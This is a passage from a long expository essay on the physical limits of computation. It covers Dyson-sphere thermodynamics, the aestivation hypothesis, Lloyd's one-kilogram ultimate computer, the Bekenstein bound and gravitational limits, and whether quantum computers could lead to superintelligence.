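| 300 K | 1.7 | 1.3 × 10^47 | 29 minutes |
| 100 K | 15 | 4 × 10^47 | 4.3 hours |
| 10 K | 1,540 | 4 × 10^48 | 18 days |

In *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones*, Scharf and Witkowski (2023) also arrive at about 10^47 erasures per second for a sphere at 290 K. They allow a thousand bit operations per FLOP, which gives at most 10^44 FLOP per second, or 10^29 human brains by Carlsmith's middle estimate. This figure assumes hardware at the Landauer limit. At the efficiency of an H100 chip, the Sun's whole output would support about 5 × 10^38 operations per second.

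Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, treats the thermodynamics more carefully. Radiation carries away 4/3 as much entropy as the simple formula Q/T gives, but some of that entropy arrived with the sunlight. The two corrections raise the figure for 300 K by about a quarter. Wright's main result is that bigger spheres bring rapidly diminishing returns, because the erasure rate grows only as the square root of the radius. Doubling the mass of a sphere of given thickness therefore raises the erasure rate by about 20%.

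The cold sphere would take far more material than the solar system contains. Wright estimates that a shell one centimetre thick at one astronomical unit needs roughly the mass of the Earth. The same shell at the 10 K radius would need more than two million Earth masses, or about seven times the mass of the Sun. All the material that Sandberg allots to Uranos would cover that sphere with a film about a tenth of a micrometre thick.

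Several writers have proposed getting around this with a "Matrioshka brain", a set of nested shells, each running on the waste heat of the shell inside it. Wright shows that at the Landauer limit the inner shells add nothing. The number of bits the machine can erase depends on how much the entropy of the light rises between the star and the outermost shell, and inner shells only change where that rise takes place.

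Nesting could still help computers that use far more energy per operation than the limit, as today's chips do. If an operation takes the same amount of energy at any temperature, each shell can reuse the star's energy before passing it on. Wright calculates that five shells between 1,000 K and 10 K could do work equal to 3.6 times the star's output, while the work done by a single shell is always less than that output.

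### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, propose that a civilisation that wants to do as much computing as possible should gather its resources, shut down and wait for the sky to get colder. It then wouldn't have to build a colder radiator. They offer this as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations. Aliens may exist but be aestivating, which means sleeping through the hot season.

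One argument for saving energy for later computation is that erasing bits will take less energy as the universe cools. Even a reversible computer has to erase bits to correct its errors, and the energy this takes is proportional to the temperature of the place where the heat ends up. The coldest place available is the cosmic microwave background, now at about 3 K. As the universe expands, this radiation will cool until, in about 1.4 × 10^12 years, it reaches a floor of about 2.7 × 10^-30 K set by the accelerating expansion. A joule saved until then would erase about 10^30 times as many bits as a joule spent today. By this reasoning, the mass-energy of the Earth alone would eventually support more computing than the mass-energy of the whole observable universe would now.

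Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge that the practical gain would be smaller. Below about 10^-8 K, quantum tunnelling replaces heat as the main source of memory errors. The background will reach that temperature in about 270 billion years. At the coldest extreme, a machine the size of a galaxy supercluster would need about 10^17 years to radiate away the heat from a single erasure. A signal would take 326 million years to cross the machine, so its owners would again do better with goals that its parts can pursue independently.

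The argument fails earlier than that, because it assumes that the background is the only place to put waste entropy. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) point out in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that erasing one bit of error uses one bit of negentropy, whatever the temperature of the sky. Negentropy is the gap between the entropy a system has and the most it could have with the same energy.

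For example, suppose two blocks each have a heat capacity of 1,000 joules per kelvin, and one is at 400 K and the other at 200 K. An ideal heat engine running between them can power a machine that erases bits and puts the entropy into the colder block. By the time both blocks reach 300 K, their combined entropy has risen by 118 joules per kelvin, which corresponds to about 1.2 × 10^25 erased bits. Together, the blocks still hold all the energy they started with. The background temperature doesn't affect the number of bits erased, so delaying the work would gain nothing.

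Bennett and colleagues say the mistake comes from confusing energy with free energy, the part that can do work. The proposal assumes that stored resources can supply work but can't absorb any entropy. Real matter can absorb a great deal of entropy, because stars, planets and gas are far from equilibrium with one another.

Waiting becomes worthwhile once everything within reach is at the same temperature. The only temperature difference left to exploit is then between that matter and the cooling sky. A civilisation that used up this difference as it appeared would get almost nothing from it, because the yield of each step is proportional to the square of a tiny temperature difference. If it waited instead, it could perform a number of bit erasures inversely proportional to the final temperature. Even then, the civilisation could postpone the need to wait by trapping background radiation in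 insulated containers and using it as another cold reservoir, as long as there was unclaimed matter to build them from.

The reply is right about the thermodynamics, and it removes the reason to wait while stars are still burning. Neither calculation fully models the far future. Bennett and colleagues treat the background as an unlimited heat sink to match the original argument, and they warn that its thinning as space expands may invalidate both calculations.

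### The effort of building

All these calculations assume the machine has already been built. In Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay that gives their own views and not the institute's, Denain and Ho complain that hardly anyone has worked out how hard such machines are to build. People often predict Dyson swarms within a few years of AI research being automated. Denain and Ho find it plausible that AI systems would improve very quickly once they did the research, but see much less analysis of how fast even very capable systems could turn designs into structures.

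The essay proposes defining one technology precisely, stating how many AI workers there are and what they can do, and calculating the time and resources they would need. It gives no estimate for a Dyson sphere. The closest precedent it cites is a study by Armstrong and Sandberg, who combined a 1980s design for self-copying space probes with a procedure for taking planets apart. They concluded that within decades humanity could launch a project to colonise the reachable universe. The only public example it gives that adds explicit assumptions about AI is by Damon Binder, who designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plentiful robot labour and found that it could double in size in a matter of weeks.

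The time needed to build a sphere of solar panels around the Sun depends more on the doubling time than on the sphere's final size. Wright puts the total area of solar panels in Earth orbit at very roughly 0.1 square kilometres. A sphere with a radius of one astronomical unit has an area of 2.8 × 10^17 square kilometres, so reaching it would take about 61 doublings. That would take a little over two years at two weeks per doubling, or 51 years at ten months per doubling, which is the current rate for the record power of AI data centres.

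Either pace would have to continue long after the builders had run out of convenient material and started dismantling planets. Pulling the Earth apart against its own gravity takes about 2 × 10^32 joules, which the Sun emits in about a week. But only a nearly finished sphere around the Sun could collect that much energy in a week, and the builders would have to dismantle the first planet before the sphere existed.

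## A one-kilogram computer at the limits of physics

A planet-sized computer has plenty of energy, but signal delay slows it considerably. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated how fast a computer small enough to carry could run and how much it could store if all its mass were available as energy for computing. His "ultimate laptop" has a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. He derived its maximum speed from its energy and its maximum memory from its entropy.

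### Energy and speed

The speed limit comes from a theorem published in 1998 by Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*. Physicists call two quantum states orthogonal if a measurement can always tell them apart. The theorem states that a system with average energy E above its lowest level needs a time of at least

t = πħ/2E

to get from one state to an orthogonal one. Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, explain why such a move can count as one logical operation: only orthogonal states can be told apart with certainty, so they treat the move as flipping a qubit.

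A single qubit can flip in exactly this time:

1. Someone applies a field that gives the qubit two energy levels, 0 and 2E. The lower level is the combination (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and the upper level is (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2, where |0⟩ and |1⟩ stand for the two bit values.
2. The qubit starts as |0⟩, which contains both levels in equal parts, so its average energy is E.
3. As time passes, the phase of the upper part turns through an angle of 2Et/ħ, while the lower part stays as it was.
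4. When the angle reaches π, the upper part has changed sign and the qubit is in state |1⟩. This happens at t = πħ/2E.

With an average energy of one electronvolt, about that of a covalent bond, the flip takes 10^-15 seconds.

The general proof starts from the overlap between the starting state and the state at time t, S = Σ p_n e^(-iE_n t/ħ), where p_n is the probability of finding the system at energy E_n. The two states are orthogonal when S = 0. For any x ≥ 0, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Setting x = E_n t/ħ and averaging over the energies gives Re S ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ + (2/π) Im S. When S = 0, its real and imaginary parts are both zero, so 2Et/πħ must be at least 1.

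An older theorem gave the same formula with the spread of the energy in place of the average. That theorem alone would allow a system with a modest average energy to run very fast, because its energy spread can be enormous. Margolus and Levitin ruled this out by proving the limit for average energy. They also showed that a system stepping through a long series of different states can change state at most half as fast as one alternating between two.

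One kilogram has an energy of mc², or 9.0 × 10^16 joules. Dividing this by πħ/2 gives 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Lloyd points out that this total doesn't depend on the design. If N gates share the energy equally, each runs at 1/N the speed of a single gate with all of it, so the total is the same.

The figure is the combined rate of all parts of the machine, not the speed of one chain of steps. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations, or nearly 10^31 transistor switches at 15,000 switches per operation, the figure for an H100. The ultimate laptop could perform one operation for each of those switches in about 10^-20 seconds. Light travels four trillionths of a metre in that time, far less than the width of an atom, so different parts of the machine could not use one another's results.

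Today's computers are much slower partly because nearly all of their energy is locked up in the mass of their atoms, and partly because they use billions of electrons to represent each bit. Lloyd notes that small quantum computers already flip their qubits at the limiting speed, if E counts only the energy of the interaction that flips them.

Hans Bremermann proposed a similar limit in 1962. His figure is mc²/h, where h is 2πħ. For one kilogram, this is 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second, exactly a quarter of Lloyd's figure. The two are close because there is only one way to combine an energy and Planck's constant into a rate, apart from a numerical factor. But Bremermann's argument was about the energy needed to communicate a bit. Lloyd reports that critics accused Bremermann of misinterpreting the uncertainty relation between energy and time, and of overlooking cases in which several states share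 the same energy.

### Memory from hot radiation

The most bits that a kilogram of matter in a litre can store is its largest possible entropy. Entropy is highest when the energy is spread at random over as many particles as possible. Heavy particles use up energy as mass, so light ones dominate, and Lloyd estimates the maximum by treating the whole kilogram as photons:

1. The energy density is 9.0 × 10^16 joules per litre, or 9.0 × 10^19 joules per cubic metre.
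2. Radiation at temperature T has an energy density of aT⁴, where a is 7.57 × 10^-16. The temperature is therefore 5.9 × 10^8 K.
3. The entropy of radiation is 4E/3T, which comes to 2.0 × 10^8 joules per kelvin.
4. One bit is k ln 2, or 9.6 × 10^-24 joules per kelvin, so the memory is 2.1 × 10^31 bits.

Including other light particles would raise the memory figure only slightly. Entropy grows with the fourth root of the number of particle types, so ten thousand times as many types would give ten times the memory.

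The calculation uses temperature to count the machine's possible states. The machine is in one exactly known state while it computes, so its entropy is zero. An observer who didn't know the program would see what looked like radiation at almost a billion degrees. Lloyd assumes complete control over that state and complete insulation from outside disturbance, and expects both to be difficult to achieve.

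At full memory, each bit flips about 2.5 × 10^19 times per second. Light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross the machine's ten centimetres, and each bit flips about eight billion times in that interval. The comparable ratio for Zeus, Sandberg's computer larger than the Earth, is 40 billion, so the parts of the one-kilogram machine are nearly as isolated from one another as those of Zeus.

Lloyd also describes a milder version made of ordinary matter. A kilogram contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei, each of which could store one bit. The electrical interactions between nuclei and electrons would allow about 10^15 operations per bit per second, or 10^40 operations per second in total, though loading data into such a large memory would be difficult. This version has a millionth of the hot machine's memory and a much smaller fraction of its speed, but it doesn't require turning the matter into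 radiation.

### The Bekenstein bound

Lloyd's memory figure depends on which particles exist. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed a limit that doesn't. If a system has total energy E, including its mass, and fits inside a sphere of radius R, the number of bits it can hold is at most

2πRE/(ħc ln 2).

Bekenstein arrived at it through black holes. In 1972, as a graduate student, he asked what happens to the second law of thermodynamics when a box of hot gas falls into a black hole and the gas's entropy disappears from view. He proposed that the black hole has entropy proportional to its surface area, and that this entropy rises enough to make up for the loss.

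*Black hole entropy and the Bekenstein bound* (Bousso, 2018) explains how the bound follows from the second law. To try to break that law, someone would use a box to add as much entropy to a black hole as possible with as little energy as possible. The best way is to lower the box slowly on a string, which extracts most of its energy as work, and let go just above the surface. But the centre of a box of radius R can't get closer to the surface than R before part of the box falls in. Released at that point, a box with initial energy E still adds enough mass to raise the black hole's entropy by 2πRE/ħc, in units of k. If the second law holds, the box can't have contained more entropy than that. The strength of gravity and the size of the black hole cancel out, so the limit seems to apply to any object anywhere.

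Physicists argued over the bound for two decades. William Unruh and Robert Wald maintained that quantum effects near the black hole already preserve the second law, which would make the bound unnecessary. Others found apparent counterexamples, such as quantum fields that have negative energy when confined in a cavity. Bekenstein answered that E must include the energy of the walls. The species problem was harder to dismiss. If nature had n kinds of photon, a pulse of unknown kind would carry an extra log₂ n bits without any extra energy. With enough kinds of photon, the pulse's information would exceed any limit based only on energy and size.

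The difficulty was that nobody had defined the entropy of a region precisely. Even in empty space, quantum fluctuations link each region to its surroundings, which makes the entropy of any region with a sharp edge infinite. Casini (2008), in *Relative entropy and the Bekenstein bound*, built on work by Marolf, Minic and Ross and subtracted the entropy the same region would have if empty. He replaced the product of radius and energy with a weighted sum of the energy in the region, also measured relative to empty space. With these definitions, the bound is equivalent to the statement that relative entropy, a measure of how easily two states can be told apart, is never negative, which mathematicians had already proved.

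The same subtraction solves the species problem. More kinds of photon also mean more kinds of fluctuation in empty space, which make the pulse harder to distinguish from the background, so the difference in entropy levels off. Casini's argument used an approximation that ignores very short distances, but according to *The Bekenstein Bound* (2018), Longo and Xu later made it rigorous.

Casini concluded that the bound adds no new constraint once quantum effects are included, because it already follows from quantum field theory. Its exact scope still depends on definitions. *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?* (2023) reports that some exotic forms of quantum communication can exceed the bound. *Relative entropy for λφ⁴ in the Rindler wedge* (2026) uses a different rigorous version, which limits the relative entropy itself.

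A one-litre sphere has a radius of 6.2 centimetres, so the bound for one kilogram is 1.6 × 10^42 bits, about 75 billion times the thermal figure. To reach it, the machine would have to store each bit using only 5.6 × 10^-26 joules, the energy of a photon with a wavelength of about 3.5 metres. Waves that long don't fit in a litre. The longest waves that do fit come in only a few distinct patterns, and adding more photons to the same pattern creates few new distinguishable states. Storing 10^31 bits therefore takes a vast number of patterns, which requires short wavelengths and so a high energy for each photon.

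The thermal figure is therefore the tighter limit for a machine made of known particles. By Lloyd's fourth-root rule, raising it to the Bekenstein bound would require about 10^43 times as many particle types. A one-kilogram black hole would reach the bound, but it is so small that it would hold far fewer bits than the litre of radiation.

### Errors leave through the surface

Quantum computers that use error-correcting codes, and even reversible computers, have to get rid of the records of the errors they correct. Those records can leave only through the machine's surface, and no faster than light.

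Lloyd assumes that the machine radiates its errors away at its own temperature of 5.9 × 10^8 K. His formula then gives a maximum rate of 1.2 × 10^42 bits per second for each square metre of surface. (The paper prints six times this number, apparently because it already includes the six faces of a cube, but the total is correct.) A one-litre cube has a surface of 0.06 square metres, so it can radiate about 7 × 10^40 bits per second. The machine performs 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, so it can correct its errors only if no more than about one operation in ten billion goes wrong.

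Even at that error rate, the machine would radiate 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun. It would need to receive the same power in usable form, replacing its entire mass-energy about every 0.2 nanoseconds. Lloyd takes this as a clear sign that the machine would have to run below the maximum speed.

He also derives a general rule that the highest tolerable error rate is roughly the time a bit takes to flip divided by the time light takes to cross the machine. A larger machine running at the same speed has to be more reliable, because volume grows faster than surface area.

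In their later paper on physical complexity, Reilly and Lloyd show that clever programming can't avoid this requirement. If each step fails with a small probability ε, then t steps introduce about t × ε log₂(1/ε) bits of entropy. To remove this entropy, the machine needs fresh bits in a known state, such as all zeros, in proportion to the number of steps. Bennett's method of running a program backwards clears the scratch memory for reuse, but it doesn't restore bits that noise has randomised.

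This formula also implies a stricter limit on the error rate than Lloyd's original limit, which counts one bit per error. If one operation in ten billion fails, identifying the one that failed takes more than 30 bits. With those extra bits included, the surface can remove error records fast enough only if no more than about one operation in 300 billion fails. Storing the records inside the machine hardly helps, because records produced at the maximum rate the surface can remove them would fill all 2.1 × 10^31 bits of memory in 0.3 nanoseconds.

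### Jordan's objection

The Margolus–Levitin theorem limits how quickly a system can reach an orthogonal state. Lloyd's speed limit also assumes that each operation takes the machine to an orthogonal state. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, describes a theoretical machine that violates this assumption. It runs a program of G gates while passing through only about three orthogonal states, however large G is.

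One part of the machine holds the data, and another is a clock, a row of qubits that are all 0 except for a single 1. When the 1 moves forward a place, the interaction between the two parts applies the next gate to the data, and when it moves back, the interaction undoes that gate. Jordan spreads the 1 over roughly G places at once, as a wave that travels along the row. He also pads the program with idle steps at both ends, so that the wave starts where no gate has acted yet and finishes where all of them have.

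A wave that broad looks almost the same after moving forward one place, so one gate barely changes the state of the whole machine. The wave has to travel about its own width to reach an orthogonal state, and by then the machine has carried out a number of gates comparable to G. A broad, smooth wave also has very little energy, so the number of gates per second per joule grows in proportion to G, without limit. When any particular gate acts is very uncertain, but the gates always act in order because the clock has to pass through its positions in sequence. In Jordan's worked example, the machine finishes with the right answer at least 88% of the time.

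The construction shows that energy alone does not limit computing speed, a point that the review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) discusses alongside Lloyd's calculation. But it does not yet make an unlimited number of operations per second possible. If the interactions between qubits have a fixed strength, the machine's advantage is that it uses less energy, and its clock runs no faster as programs get longer. Jordan left open whether a machine could run arbitrarily fast with both its energy and its interactions limited. He also knew of no proof that computing at such low energies could withstand noise. The simplest version needs at least one clock qubit for every gate in the program, so a long computation needs many qubits.

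Jordan suggests restoring a speed limit by assuming that qubits can be packed only so densely and that signals can travel only so fast. A gate between two neighbouring qubits then takes at least as long as a signal needs to pass between them. If Lloyd's 2.1 × 10^31 bits are spread evenly through a litre, neighbours are 3.6 × 10^-12 metres apart, and light covers that distance in 1.2 × 10^-20 seconds. With all the bits paired in two-bit gates, the machine could perform about 9 × 10^50 operations per second, less than twice Lloyd's figure. His figure therefore remains a reasonable ceiling for a litre of hot radiation, as long as its bits can't be packed more tightly than the thermal calculation allows.

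### Limits from gravity

Gravity might limit the computer further. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* (Gambini, Porto and Pullin, 2005) starts from the problem of building a perfect clock. A more accurate clock has to be more massive, but too much mass in a small space collapses into a black hole. Earlier arguments of this kind suggest that no clock can measure an interval t to better than about t_P^(2/3) t^(1/3), where t_P is the Planck time, 5.4 × 10^-44 seconds. For an interval of one second, the error would be at least about 10^-29 seconds.

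This error is tiny, but it matters for a machine this fast. If time means only what a physical clock shows, quantum states measured against an imperfect clock slowly lose the exact phases that quantum logic relies on. The error per operation increases steeply with the energy in each gate. Gambini and colleagues calculate that if the machine put all its energy into one gate, the nominal error probability would be about 10^9, so the gate would fail completely.

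The machine can run faster when many gates share the energy. Even so, it must leave most of its energy unused so that errors don't occur faster than it can export them through its surface. Gambini and colleagues put the limit at about 10^47 operations per second for parallel work and 10^42 for serial work. The version made of ordinary matter can still reach its full 10^40 operations per second in parallel.

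These reductions depend on two assumptions beyond ordinary quantum mechanics: that time is defined only by physical clocks, and that the limit on clocks is a real law. Both may be right, but the arguments for them rely on expectations about quantum gravity, for which physicists don't have a theory. The assumptions are therefore a weaker basis for a limit than the theorem Lloyd uses.

In *Physical limits on information processing*, Hsu asks how fast a device of a given size could run if its mass were not fixed. He combines the Margolus–Levitin theorem with the hoop conjecture, which states that enough energy squeezed into a small enough space forms a black hole. A one-litre sphere can hold about 4 × 10^25 kilograms, or seven times the mass of the Earth, before it collapses. At Lloyd's rate per kilogram, that much mass could perform about 2 × 10^76 operations per second.

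Hsu's limit is far too high to affect a one-kilogram machine. It matters mainly for larger ones, because the maximum speed grows only with the cube root of the volume. A device with eight times the volume has only twice the maximum speed. Simulations of collapsing stars and colliding particles support the hoop conjecture, but Hsu also treats each operation as a move to an orthogonal state, so Jordan's objection applies to his result too.

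### Matter at almost a billion degrees

Lloyd does not explain how to build a computer that works at these limits. His figures describe a litre of radiation at 5.9 × 10^8 K, which he compares to a thermonuclear explosion and to "a little piece of the Big Bang". It would hold as much energy as about 21 million tonnes of TNT. Its outward pressure would be 3 × 10^19 pascals, nearly 200 million times the pressure at which Sandberg estimated that carbon bonds break. No known material could contain it, and without a container it would fly apart in less than a nanosecond.

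Nobody has specified the gates for such a machine. The speed of a gate depends on the energy of the interaction between its parts. Lloyd's total assumes that all of the machine's mass-energy takes part in such interactions, but real forces are weaker than this requires. Lloyd calculates that a gate using the electric force between two charged particles takes about 215 times as long as light takes to travel between them. At the spacing of the bits in the hot machine, such gates would perform about 4 × 10^48 operations per second in total, less than a hundredth of Lloyd's total. Photons cannot form these gates because they have no charge, and they hardly interact with one another.

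To program the machine, someone would have to prepare a starting state whose evolution performs the desired computation. Lloyd thinks such states exist, because almost any quantum system can carry out any computation if its interactions can be controlled. But he grants that nobody can control matter at these energies, and that it is an open question whether anyone ever will.

Lloyd's example of a computation under extreme conditions is a collision between two heavy nuclei in the accelerator at Brookhaven. He estimates that the collision performs about 10,000 operations on 10,000 bits in 10^-25 seconds. Physicists can choose the momenta and internal states of the nuclei beforehand, which is a kind of programming. He doesn't expect it to be used for tasks such as word processing, because the collision computes its own outcome.

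## Quantum computers and the problems that stay hard

Lloyd's one-kilogram machine would be a quantum computer, and nobody knows how to build it. Much smaller quantum computers already exist, and some writers on superintelligence have high hopes for them. In 1998 Bostrom linked superintelligence to the growth in computing power that quantum technology might bring. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote in 2013 that quantum computing would be one of several technologies behind a singularity, a breakthrough after which change becomes impossible to foresee. Yampolskiy predicted in 2018 that quantum computers would bring the singularity closer. *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence* (Grabowska and Gunia, 2024) cites all three and argues that these hopes are mistaken.

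### The argument against a quantum route

Their main argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. People who expect a singularity expect it to come from growth in computing power.
2. Ordinary computers can't keep supplying that growth, because transistors can shrink only so far and physics limits every machine.
3. Quantum computers would therefore have to cross two barriers that stop ordinary ones. Some problems have no solution by any Turing machine, and others have only solutions that take impractically long.
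4. Crossing the first barrier would take something infinite, such as unlimited memory or perfectly precise measurement. The Bekenstein bound and Bremermann's limit rule this out for a finite machine.
5. Crossing the second would mean quickly solving the hardest problems whose answers are easy to check. Qubits give up too little information when someone measures them, and computer scientists conjecture that no quantum computer can do it.
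6. Quantum computers therefore do not lead to superintelligence through a singularity.

Grabowska and Gunia reject two other routes. One is running today's learning algorithms on quantum hardware. The other starts from Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff's theory that consciousness arises from quantum processes in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons. Critics reply that the brain's warm, wet environment would destroy delicate quantum states almost at once. Grabowska and Gunia add that people are bad at tasks that suit quantum computers, such as factoring. This is weaker evidence against the theory, because people are also bad at multiplying long numbers, a task that suits networks of simple switches.

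### Why n qubits hold only n readable bits

Two qubits have four weights, for 00, 01, 10 and 11, and each additional qubit doubles that number. The weights of the separate qubits aren't enough to describe the whole system, because qubits can be entangled, meaning their states are linked. Describing 300 qubits would take about 2 × 10^90 weights, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

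Measuring the qubits produces a single string of n bits rather than the weights themselves. The probability of each string is the squared size of its weight. The qubits are then in the state for that string, so measuring them again gives the same string.

In 1973 Alexander Holevo proved that no cleverer measurement gets around this. Suppose a sender chooses message x with probability p_x and encodes it in the state ρ_x. On average, the receiver can learn at most

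S(ρ) − Σ p_x S(ρ_x)

bits, where ρ is the average of the states sent and S is the quantum version of entropy. For n qubits, S(ρ) is at most n, so the receiver learns at most n bits.

A related result is that if a sender encodes one of N equally likely messages in n qubits, the receiver can identify it with probability at most 2^n/N, the same limit as with n ordinary bits. The proof is short. Any measurement assigns an operator E_x to each message x. If ρ_x is the state sent for x, the probability of reading x correctly is Tr(E_x ρ_x), which is never more than Tr(E_x). The operators add up to the identity, whose trace is 2^n, so the average probability over the N messages is at most 2^n/N. With one qubit and four messages, the receiver is right at most half the time.

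Holevo's theorem limits the length of the answer a quantum computer can return, but not the difficulty of the problems it can solve. The solution to a puzzle with 100 yes-or-no choices is only 100 bits long, so the theorem doesn't prevent a quantum computer from finding it quickly. Grabowska and Gunia's fifth premise therefore needs different support.

The weights are useful before the measurement because they can be negative, so different paths to the same outcome can cancel. *The Essence of Quantum Theory for Computers* (Parke, 2018) describes quantum computing as using interfering alternatives. A good quantum algorithm makes the paths to wrong answers cancel and the paths to right answers reinforce each other. Programmers know how to arrange this only for some problems.

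### What quantum computers can compute

A Turing machine can compute anything that a quantum computer can, though it may need far longer. It can simulate n qubits by writing down their 2^n weights and updating them after each gate. Rounding the weights causes little error, because the errors from successive gates only add up, so a program twice as long needs just one more bit of precision. At 64 bits per weight, 100 qubits would take about 8 × 10^31 bits, four times the memory of Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, but a Turing machine's tape is endless. A quantum computer therefore can't solve the halting problem, because a Turing machine could then solve it by simulating the quantum computer, and Turing proved that no Turing machine can. This argument supports the fourth premise more directly than the Bekenstein bound does, although it doesn't cover schemes that use time dilation to fit infinitely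 many steps into a finite time.

The second barrier is about time. Computer scientists sort yes-or-no problems into classes by how the number of steps grows with the length of the input:

- P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can settle in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.
- NP contains the problems for which every "yes" has a proof that an ordinary computer can check in polynomial time. An example is whether a group of guests can sit at three tables without any two enemies sharing one. Finding a seating plan may be hard, but checking one is easy.
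- BQP contains the problems that a quantum computer can settle in polynomial time with at least a two-thirds chance of being right. Repeating the run and taking the majority answer makes the chance of error as small as anyone wants.

The hardest problems in NP are NP-complete, and the seating problem is one of them. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists think no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

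BQP and NP overlap, although Grabowska and Gunia write at one point that they don't. Both contain every problem in P, and both contain factoring when it is posed as the question of whether a number has a factor below a given size. The conjecture is that BQP contains none of the NP-complete problems.

### Factoring and simulating matter

A classical computer can factor any number in finite time by trying every possible divisor, although Grabowska and Gunia also say that this was impossible before Peter Shor published his quantum algorithm in 1994. Factoring is hard because even the best known classical methods, which are much faster than trying every divisor, take time that grows faster than any fixed power of the number's length.

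Shor's algorithm turns factoring into finding how often a sequence repeats. To factor 15:

1. Choose a number that has no factor in common with 15, such as 7.
2. Divide the powers of 7 by 15 and list the remainders. They are 7, 4, 13, 1, 7, 4, 13, 1 and so on, so the sequence repeats every four steps.
3. It follows that 7⁴ − 1 is a multiple of 15. This number equals (7² − 1)(7² + 1), or 48 × 50.
4. The largest common factor of 48 and 15 is 3, and that of 50 and 15 is 5. These are the factors of 15.

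For a number with hundreds of digits, the second step takes an ordinary computer far too long. A quantum computer computes the remainders for a combination of all the exponents at once. It then applies a transformation that makes the weights cancel except at frequencies that fit the repetition. One measurement gives one of these frequencies, and an ordinary computer can usually work out the period from it. If the period is unsuitable, the user starts again with a different number.

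Quantum computers also have an exponential advantage in simulating quantum matter. Describing the state of n interacting two-state particles takes 2^n weights, but n qubits can represent that state directly, and a sequence of gates can imitate the forces between the particles. Such simulations could help chemists study reactions or design materials. However, finding the lowest-energy state of an arbitrary system appears to be hard even for a quantum computer.

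In both cases, the exponential gain is over the best known classical methods, and nobody has proved that better ones don't exist.

### Searching without clues

Many problems have no known pattern that a quantum computer could exploit. In the extreme case, a test can recognise the right answer among N candidates, but a failed test gives no hint about which candidate to try next. An ordinary computer then needs about N/2 tests on average.

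In 1996 Lov Grover found a quantum method that takes about (π/4)√N tests to find the one right answer among N candidates. It first gives every candidate the same weight, 1/√N. Each round flips the sign of the right candidate's weight and then reflects all the weights about their average. With four candidates, each weight starts at 1/2. After the flip, the right candidate's weight is −1/2 and the average is 1/4. Reflecting about 1/4 changes the right candidate's weight to 1 and the others to 0, so one round finds the answer. In a long list, each round at first adds roughly 2/√N to the right candidate's weight, so the weight approaches 1 after a number of rounds proportional to √N.

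No quantum method can search a list substantially faster than Grover's algorithm. Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani proved this limit, which was known before Grover found his algorithm, according to the textbook *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation* (2025). The proof starts from a list with no right answer. The computer's T tests are spread over N candidates, so at least one candidate receives a total squared weight of at most T/N. Making that candidate the right answer changes the computer's final state by a distance of at most 2T/√N. The computer can reliably detect the change only if this distance is large enough, so T must be at least proportional to √N.

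Suppose there are 2^100 candidates, or about 1.3 × 10^30. At a billion tests per second, an ordinary computer would take about 20 trillion years on average. Grover's method needs 8.8 × 10^14 rounds, which would take about ten days at a billion rounds per second.

The number of candidates usually doubles with each extra yes-or-no choice, so a square-root speedup only halves the exponent. For some hard optimisation problems with n variables, *Dequantizing Short-Path Quantum Algorithms* (2026) gives a quantum method whose running time grows roughly as 2^((1−c)n/2), where c is a positive constant. This is the square root of its classical counterpart's running time, but still exponential.

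The proof applies only when a test reveals nothing beyond pass or fail. An NP-complete problem comes with a full description that a program can study, and a fast quantum method might use a pattern in that description. The square-root limit is therefore strong evidence for the fifth premise but does not prove it.

### Does superintelligence need to cross the barriers?

The third premise is the weakest. As Yampolskiy pointed out in his reply to Walsh, a machine doesn't have to solve undecidable problems to count as superintelligent. Nor does it have to solve NP-complete problems quickly, since people can't do that either. People deal with hard problems by settling for good answers or using patterns in the cases they meet, and a machine could do the same more skillfully. Grabowska and Gunia themselves remark that researchers who discuss superintelligence usually don't mention hypercomputation,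 so their argument refutes a claim that few of those researchers make.

A quantum computer is exponentially faster than a conventional one on a few kinds of problem and at most modestly faster on many others, but it would run ordinary programs far more slowly. It therefore wouldn't provide the general increase in computing power that people hope for.

Even so, a quantum computer could contribute to superintelligence. An AI system that designed drugs or materials could use one as a scientific instrument, which would give it an advantage over any rival without one. Grabowska and Gunia say in their introduction that quantum computers cannot contribute, but in their abstract they say only that superintelligence won't come "solely through quantum technologies". The second claim is much easier to defend, but Goertzel would have agreed with it, since he expected several technologies to be involved.

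### How error correction works

About one in a thousand operations on today's physical qubits goes wrong, so a long program is almost certain to fail without protection. An ordinary computer can protect a bit by keeping three copies and taking a majority vote. That doesn't work for qubits, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, and measuring a qubit destroys its combination of 0 and 1.

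A quantum error-correcting code spreads the state of one logical qubit over several physical ones. The simplest example turns a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ into a|000⟩ + b|111⟩. The machine then uses extra check qubits to test whether the first two qubits agree and whether the last two agree. If the first qubit has flipped, the first test fails and the second passes, which identifies the faulty qubit without revealing a or b. Practical codes also check for errors in the sign between the two terms. After each round, the machine resets its check qubits, which erases the error records and releases at least the heat required by Landauer's principle.

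The distance d of a code is the smallest number of single-qubit errors that can change one valid state into another without any check noticing. The code can correct any (d − 1)/2 errors, so a failure usually takes (d + 1)/2 of them at once. For many codes, the error rate of the logical qubit is proportional to

(p/p_th)^((d+1)/2),

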